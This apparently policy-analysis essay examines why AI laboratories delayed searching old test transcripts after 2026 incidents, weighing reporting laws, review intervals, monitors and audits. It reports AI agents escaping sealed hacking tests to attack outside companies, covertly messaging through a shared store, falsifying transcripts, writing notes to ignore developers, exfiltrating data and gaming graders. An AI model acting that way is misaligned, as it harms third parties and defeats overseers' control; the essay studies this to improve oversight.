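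Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, examine the effects of making companies publish what they learn. If companies already have the information, mandatory disclosure is better because customers can use it. But companies may gather more information when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep bad news to themselves. This effect can be large enough to make voluntary disclosure better for society. Under strict liability the two rules work equally well, because the company pays for the harm whether or not it discloses the risk.

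The decision model gives a similar result. Suppose s is 5%, E is $200 million, and H is now $5 million because fixing the fault would prevent further trouble. If the laboratory may repair the fault quietly for $2 million, it gains $3 million by finding it. If it must also disclose the case, D rises to $20 million. Disclosure removes the $10 million expected cost of exposure by others, but the laboratory still loses $5 million overall, so it doesn't look.

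Fixing a failure quietly protects future victims but doesn't tell past ones what happened. Polinsky and Shavell's comparison also applies less well here than to ordinary products. The customers in their comparison can use a warning to decide whether to buy, but the companies that Claude attacked had not chosen to deal with Anthropic. A rule that encouraged secret searches would help those companies much less.

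### When the reporting clocks start

California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. The deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that discovers one seven months after it happened isn't late merely because of that delay.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
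| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that it happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The California wording comes from the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. The New York wording comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, confirms that the final version kept this wording. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also identifies New York's "reasonable belief" standard as a difference between the two laws.

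That standard makes it harder to delay a report by avoiding a formal conclusion. A laboratory whose staff had read a transcript of a serious incident could not easily wait for the full investigation before reporting it. It is less clear whether a laboratory has learned the relevant facts when a classifier has flagged a transcript but nobody has read it. In the earlier example, the large search produced about 9,200 false alarms, which ten people working full-time would need nearly four weeks to check. A transcript of a real incident could sit unread among them for most of that time.

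Not searching old transcripts is therefore a fairly good defence against a charge of late reporting, but not against every charge. The New York law requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a developer promised to search old transcripts every quarter and didn't, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But the developer writes the framework, so it could promise only live monitoring and sampling. The act also leaves duties under other laws in place, including any duty to take reasonable care.

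The reporting laws probably had little influence on what laboratories did in 2026, because the known break-ins appear to fall outside them. A state emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that OpenAI's attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's finding that none of the OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta cases triggered the law.

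The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. New York's version has four categories. The first three are theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the first three of California's matching categories don't fit the Hugging Face attack and that the fourth is uncertain. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts, but the law would also require evidence of the greater catastrophic risk.

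If Anthropic's July incidents had qualified, it would have easily met California's deadline, because it published its report six days after finding them. New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on the Monday when Anthropic notified the victims. Anthropic found the January break-in in August and published it on 9 September, at least nine days later. Both laws would have allowed Anthropic to report to the state before publishing, and both exempt such reports from public-records requests, which reduces the risk of publicity from reporting.

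California's approach relies on companies already having the information. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as trusting developers to manage risks and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies power to verify their claims. They think the state still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A lower reporting threshold would bring in more reports of known incidents, but a company would still have nothing to report about transcripts it had never searched.

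### Other explanations for the delay

Anthropic may not have known what to look for. Staff have little reason to search for attacks on real companies in an environment they believe is sealed. The timing fits this explanation well, since the search began two days after OpenAI showed that such attacks could happen. But a test's isolation is an obvious thing to check, and staff could have routinely scanned for outside addresses without foreseeing the details of an attack.

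Ignorance explains less of what happened at OpenAI, where some staff saw the warning signs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces them to May. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note for other agents in a shared software store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to exchange messages. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the store as a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

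A security tool raised another alert on 27 June. The staff who investigated connected it to a hacking evaluation in which agents were using the store to communicate and move through the network, but they advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' heavy use made the store unavailable, and responders then discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI closed that route and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The events that led to the Hugging Face attack began the next day.

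After the June alert, a search of old transcripts for notes in the store would probably have found the messages from May. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or what it meant. It accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says the company knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. The company had received several triggers, but the people who saw them either didn't recognise their importance or didn't pass them on.

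Staff shortages also contributed, apparently because Anthropic gave evaluations too low a priority. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 its system for reviewing training environments was "under strain" because the company was creating environments faster than it could check them. People had to judge each flag, and problems were arriving faster than they could fix them. But the company found 150 engineers for security work that same spring, and the July search took only a day to find the first three incidents.

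Responsibility was also divided, with Irregular building the test environments and Anthropic supplying the models and later searching the transcripts. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two, and each could easily have assumed that the other had checked it. The incidents at Google, Meta and OpenAI that involved Irregular support this explanation. They had related causes, and none of the four laboratories is known to have caught its case before the summer disclosures.

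When responsibility is divided, transcripts can go unsearched even if no one decided against searching them. Suppose a check costs $100,000 and would save the laboratory and the testing firm $75,000 each. Together they would gain $50,000, but neither would pay for the check alone.

None of this shows why a particular laboratory didn't search. No laboratory has published a record of a manager rejecting a proposed review because of what it might find. Laboratories can also respond to incentives without anyone calculating them, for example by assigning staff to the teams whose work improves the next model. And outsiders couldn't tell a laboratory that searched, found something and kept quiet from one that never searched.

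Anthropic's conduct after July is some evidence against the idea that it preferred not to know. It published within a week, widened the search after finding a fourth case and agreed to let METR investigate. But by then several companies were under scrutiny and the risk of exposure had risen, so a purely self-interested company might have done the same. Its earlier decisions would be better evidence, and METR's interviews with employees could help explain them.

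### Why laboratories search anyway

Laboratories have the strongest private reason to search past transcripts when a failure damages their own models. To test how much harm faulty training environments can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own scoring and, to satisfy an automatic grader, to give advice on making biological weapons. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much.

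In the decision model, such a fault has a large H, so a search can pay even if no outsider would learn of the problem. If H is $30 million, D is $20 million and s is zero, finding a case gains $10 million. This may help explain why Anthropic had software review all its training environments before and during runs, but only a sample of transcripts from most evaluations. An environment that lets a model cheat can spoil the next model, whereas an attack on an outside company during a test mostly harms that company. The difference also fits a simpler explanation, that Anthropic had been looking for cheating since Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had not thought to look for break-ins.

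Trust gives companies another reason to search. In its July report, Anthropic pointed out that it had found its incidents through a "proactive review" before the victims noticed, and contrasted this with OpenAI's case. It could make that claim only because it had searched. It also encouraged other laboratories to do the same. After its own incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. A company that has disclosed a case has less to lose from stricter reporting rules than a competitor that hasn't looked, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for its request.

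How outsiders treat a company that comes forward affects D for the next company. Wijk and colleagues say that, while investigating OpenAI, they worried that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outside researchers after a serious incident. They acknowledge that this worry influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The dilemma is hard to avoid, because gentler treatment gives a laboratory less reason to avoid looking but may give the public a less critical account of what it found.

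## What would make earlier review worth paying for?

Frequent review is worth paying for when undiscovered cases keep causing harm. With the invented figures below, the best interval is about eight weeks. But a schedule helps only if someone knows what to look for, which Anthropic learned in 2026 from another company's disclosure.

### How often to review

Suppose a review costs c, serious cases arise k times a year, and each does harm h per year until the laboratory finds it. If the laboratory reviews transcripts every T years, it spends c/T a year. A case can begin at any point between two reviews, so it goes unfound for T/2 years on average, and these cases do khT/2 of harm a year before they are found.

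yearly cost = c/T + khT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where a small change in T moves the two by equal amounts, which happens when c/T² = kh/2. Solving for T gives:

T = √(2c ÷ kh)

If c is $0.5 million, k is 4 and h is $10 million, T is 0.158 years, or about eight weeks.

| Interval | Reviews ($ million a year) | Harm from delay ($ million a year) | Total ($ million a year) |
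|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 week | 26.00 | 0.38 | 26.38 |
| 4 weeks | 6.50 | 1.54 | 8.04 |
| 8 weeks | 3.25 | 3.08 | 6.33 |
| 26 weeks | 1.00 | 10.00 | 11.00 |
| 52 weeks | 0.50 | 20.00 | 20.50 |

The figures don't have to be very accurate. A laboratory that misjudges the rate of cases by a factor of four chooses an interval twice or half as long as the best one, which raises its total cost by 25%. Anthropic's four known incidents in about 17 months of hacking tests would make k, the rate of cases, roughly three a year if there were no others.

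The best interval between reviews depends more on whose harm is counted. If the laboratory bears only a tenth of the harm, its own best interval is 26 weeks, compared with eight when all the harm is counted.

The formula also assumes that a review finds every case. If each review finds half of them and the misses are independent, the average wait is 1.5T instead of T/2, and the best interval falls to just under five weeks. Later reviews can catch the missed cases only if they include the older transcripts and don't repeat the same mistake. Anthropic's July search left out the transcript of the January break-in, so repeating that search every month would not have found it.

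### When most of the harm comes at once

The formula fits stolen passwords, which stay usable until the victim changes them, better than it fits Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, which 15 systems installed in the hour or so it was online. A review the next morning would have been too late to prevent those installations, but the systems' owners could still have been warned.

If each case also does an immediate harm g, the yearly cost becomes:

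yearly cost = c/T + k(g + hT/2)

The immediate harm, g, doesn't affect the best interval between reviews, because no review can undo it. If g is $9.5 million and the continuing harm is $0.5 million a year, the smaller continuing harm lengthens the best interval to 37 weeks. Reviews and delay then cost a total of $1.4 million a year, while the immediate harm costs $38 million a year however often the laboratory searches.

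A live monitor that blocked 90% of these cases would prevent $34 million of harm a year, so even an expensive one could be worth buying. It would also leave fewer cases for later reviews to find. But it can block only the failures it recognises, so the laboratory would still need reviews for the rest.

To be worth paying for, earlier review has to let the monitor act before the damage is done. Anthropic's new monitor blocks an action before it runs. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a service that checks an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for the result. The service can stop a conversation, but the agent could finish deleting a file first. OpenAI advises developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

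### When a new pattern reopens the archive

If each review covers only the transcripts recorded since the last one, the laboratory reads every transcript once, and its yearly reading cost doesn't depend on how often it reviews. So c should include only the costs that recur with each review, such as set-up and staff time.

A newly discovered failure pattern changes this because the laboratory has to search all the old transcripts again. The costs in the table are the earlier estimates for reading 481 million transcripts plus $0.5 million of other costs. The values of k and h are the same as before, but k is now the number of old cases that new patterns would reveal each year.

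| What each review reads | Cost of one review | Best interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| New transcripts only | $0.5 million | 8 weeks |
| Whole archive, with a staged filter | $1.0 million | 11 weeks |
| Whole archive, with Claude Haiku 5.5 | $1.8 million | 16 weeks |
| Whole archive, with Claude Fable 5.2 | $101.6 million | 2.3 years |

A laboratory could sensibly check new transcripts continuously or every few weeks, and save new patterns for a joint search of the archive every 11 weeks. But if it has good reason to expect to find one case of a new pattern doing $10 million of harm a year, an extra search with the staged filter pays for itself when the next scheduled search is more than five weeks away.

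### Looking for patterns nobody has described

Before July 2026, reviewers searching Anthropic's transcripts every eight weeks might have looked for cheating and missed the break-ins. Regular reviews therefore need a way to find unfamiliar failures.

OpenAI's alignment blog describes using language models to search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsens, and then to consider whether the chatbot caused this. Another step groups the results by theme. The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain misaligned behaviour.

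A doubling is useful but modest. If 1% of ordinary conversations and 2% of those with mood changes contained a fault, a careful reader would need to read about 50 conversations to find one instead of 100. Finding the mood changes also costs money, since a model has to read the conversations first. An agent in a hacking test usually has no user whose mood could change, so this method would probably not have found the break-ins.

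Another OpenAI method, LASER, could reduce the cost of review if a laboratory already has embeddings. OpenAI describes it as a combination of reasoning models and logistic classifiers, which are simple formulas that turn a list of numbers into a probability. Together they pick out the data most worth evaluating. The classifiers cost almost nothing to run, but they can still miss one strange act in a long transcript.

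For the 2026 break-ins, a routine scan for outside addresses would have been enough.

### What Anthropic changed after July

Anthropic put most of its effort into preventing incidents and catching them as they happen. While its hacking evaluations were stopped, it built the blocking monitor and moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It later added a version of the monitor to high-risk training environments, modified so that training would not reward the model for evading it, which is a risk whenever a monitor's output affects training.

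Anthropic also extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents running its best models. For patterns already on the monitor's list, this shortens the wait to hours or days. Anthropic reports that the new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its known incidents, but the company built them after studying those incidents, so the result is only weak evidence that they would catch a different failure.

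Outside organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards have a new set of rules to follow:

- Verify before every evaluation that the environment has no internet access, unless the test needs it.
- Have the model itself try to escape, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution.
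- State in the prompt which targets and actions the exercise permits.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

Checking for internet access would have made the most difference, because a test from inside the environment could have found the open connection before the first run. Requiring a solvable exercise addresses a related cause, since two of the models searched for other systems after losing contact with their targets.

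The rule about prompts should also make later searches easier. Anthropic asks partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A classifier can then check the agent's actions against an explicit rule, rather than having to determine whether a model that found a connection had done anything forbidden.

Anthropic also plans a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what to report and when. Its August list of changes doesn't include a regular schedule for searching old transcripts again.

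### OpenAI's reporting deadlines

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, focuses on how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases of misalignment after somebody notices them. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (2026), any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks.

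| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, generally for complex cases involving third parties |

OpenAI may publish a short notice before an investigation ends, but legal and security obligations can delay the details. Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, already sets deadlines of five or 15 days for reporting certain serious incidents. Those reports go to regulators, not the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

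The framework came with six reports. One described an unreleased model that had written instructions in its own notes to ignore its developers, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Another described models uploading data to public websites without asking the user. OpenAI says it observed the six behaviours in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice that incident.

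Such a framework might have prompted Anthropic to search earlier. If someone at OpenAI had immediately flagged the 26 May warning signs as a minor investigation, and OpenAI had met the 12-day target, it would have published by 11 June. If Anthropic had then responded as quickly as it did in July, its search would have started almost six weeks earlier. But OpenAI might have put a case like that on the slow track, which has no fixed deadline.

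The deadlines also don't address transcripts that nobody has read. In ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026), an analyst at the research firm Omdia called the framework "a step in the right direction" but noted that it "remains internal and voluntary". OpenAI can therefore change it or interpret it narrowly without breaking any law.

### Making it less costly to find something

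In the earlier decision model, a laboratory with a 5% chance of outside exposure loses $9 million by finding a serious case, because the finding costs it $20 million and brings $11 million in benefits. The finding would be worthwhile if it cost less than $11 million.

Shorter pauses could make earlier review worth paying for. The blog thezvi cites a report by the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI stopped training its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold because its unreleased models were showing signs of misalignment. Some pauses have to be broad because the laboratory doesn't know how far a fault has spread. A laboratory with an accurate inventory of its environments and a tested way to isolate each one could stop only the affected work. At the $1 million a day assumed earlier, a pause of one week instead of three would save $14 million.

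### Lighter penalties for faults that a company finds itself

Regulators can also lower the cost of a finding by reducing fines for violations that companies find themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has done this since the 1990s. Under *Incentives for Self-Policing*, the 2000 version of its audit policy, a company can avoid the entire punitive part of a fine if it finds the violation through a systematic audit, and 75% of that part if it finds the violation another way.

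To qualify, the company has to find the violation independently of regulators and other outsiders, report it within 21 days of discovering it, and usually correct it within 60 days. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify, and the EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule.

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) analyses why companies might avoid checking for their own environmental violations. A company needs a reason both to look for violations and to fix them, but the evidence it uncovers can increase its fines. The paper shows that fines can provide both incentives if they depend on how hard the company looked. Since a regulator often can't observe that effort, the paper considers three substitutes: how the regulator learned of the violation, whether the company disclosed it, and what the company did to correct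 it.

AI laboratories may be easier to judge than factories in this respect. A search of transcripts leaves records of which files it covered, which classifier it used and when it ran. A regulator could ask for these and give less credit for a search that left out half the archive.

Regulators can offer leniency to companies that report their own violations without weakening deterrence, by setting the discounted fine to match what a company would otherwise expect to pay. This addresses critics' objection that a company has less reason to avoid a violation if it expects to escape the fine by confessing. Suppose the fine is $10 million and a regulator has a 20% chance of discovering the violation. A company that stays silent expects to pay $2 million, so charging $2 million to one that reports leaves deterrence unchanged. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) made this argument in *Optimal Law Enforcement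 with Self-Reporting of Behavior*.

A company that has to search for its faults needs a larger gap between the fines for reported and unreported faults. If finding each fault takes $500,000 of searching on average, finding and reporting one would cost $2.5 million, against $2 million for not looking. The regulator could make the two costs equal by raising the fine for unreported faults to $12.5 million, and a higher fine would make searching cheaper than not looking. Deterrence would not fall, because a company with a fault would still pay at least $2 million.

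The evidence from the EPA's policy is less encouraging than the theory. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations companies reported under the policy were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than those found through ordinary enforcement. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. So leniency seems to work better alongside a credible threat. Neither study shows how many violations the policy helped companies discover, because companies can report violations they already knew about.

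Leniency alone would probably not have led to an earlier search in 2026. The known break-ins appear to have fallen outside the state reporting laws, so there was little penalty to waive. Even under New York's law, forgiving a first violation would save at most $1 million, lowering the example's $20 million cost to $19 million. An exclusion for serious harm, like the EPA's, might also rule out leniency in the cases that matter most.

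### Outside investigators

An investigator who can read transcripts increases the chance that someone outside the company will find a serious case. In the earlier example, raising that chance from 5% to 13% would make a $1 million search worthwhile once the failure was a known possibility. Before the trigger, when a case seemed much less likely, the search would have been worth only about $56,000 to the company, still more than the $7,000 cost of reading all 141,006 transcripts once.

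Outsiders had some access before the summer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot ran from 16 February to 16 March, shortly after the January break-in. It didn't lead any of the companies to search their hacking tests. Because it concerned their internal use of agents, it gave them little reason to examine a contractor's test environment.

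Anthropic found the missing transcripts while collecting material for METR's later request. A similar request in February might have exposed the January case six months sooner. But by August everyone involved knew to look for internet access, and in February Anthropic might have included the same transcripts without reading them.

Narrow terms can keep an outside reviewer from finding transcripts that the company overlooked. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, which helps their independence, but their agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation, the agents' earlier use of message boards, and the compromise of OpenAI's systems that continued after 13 July. A review like Jurkovic and colleagues', which was based on the company's own report, is even less likely to find such transcripts.

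Companies can also limit what outsiders publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example, although it concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research rather than an incident. At Anthropic's request, METR redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had requested redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Incident investigators need the same right, and also the right to make sure that victims learn of the incident.

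Outsiders without access to transcripts can also find cases if agents leave public traces. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history and published their report on 4 September.

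OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and it published its reporting framework 11 days after that. Exposure therefore seems to have changed OpenAI's disclosure policy quickly, but the exposure came too late to affect the July searches. A laboratory also can't count on outsiders to find every case, since the organisations that Claude attacked had noticed nothing.

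### Annual audits

Illinois will require large developers of advanced models to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. If each audit included a search of old transcripts, a case would wait an average of six months to be found. Using the figures from the review formula, that delay would cause $20 million of harm each year, so the audit should supplement a laboratory's own reviews, not replace them.

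An audit on a random date would have had roughly an even chance of falling between the January break-in and Anthropic's July search. Whether it led to a search would have depended on how the auditors worked. If they had only read the company's policies and interviewed staff, they would probably have heard that the test environments were offline. They could have found the fault in an afternoon by trying to reach the internet from inside a few of those environments.

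Auditors could also choose transcripts themselves, for example by asking for every transcript from ten randomly chosen environments. This would test whether the laboratory could locate its records, although a random sample would almost certainly miss a rare break-in.

### Warnings between companies

Of these remedies, sharing failure patterns has the best evidence from 2026. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Irregular's notices probably led to the discoveries at Google and Meta.

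Earlier warnings could have brought the searches forward. If OpenAI had told other laboratories in late May that its agents were getting around limits on internet access, and Anthropic had responded within two days, as it later did, Anthropic's search would have begun about eight weeks sooner. The January and April incidents had already happened by then, but some later ones might not have happened if Anthropic had stopped its hacking tests in May, as it did in July.

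A useful warning needs only a description of the failure, the kind of environment where it happened, and a rule for finding it, such as "look for public internet addresses in runs that should be offline". Other laboratories could run a simple text rule for under $100 in processor time. They wouldn't need the original transcripts, so the company giving the warning could leave out customers' data, stolen passwords and details of its models. If the failure involved an unpatched software flaw, the company could also describe the behaviour without explaining the flaw.

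The companies may be moving in this direction. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was holding safety talks with Anthropic and Google, and it wants to develop common disclosure criteria with other developers and regulators (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). It is not clear whether the talks include warnings about specific failures.

Private warnings don't make outside exposure more likely, so they can leave a self-interested company less willing to search, as in the decision model. An exchange would work better if members had to report within a set time whether they had searched, which transcripts they had covered and whether they had notified any victims. Members could share the warnings confidentially, but victims would still need to know which company's agent had entered their systems.
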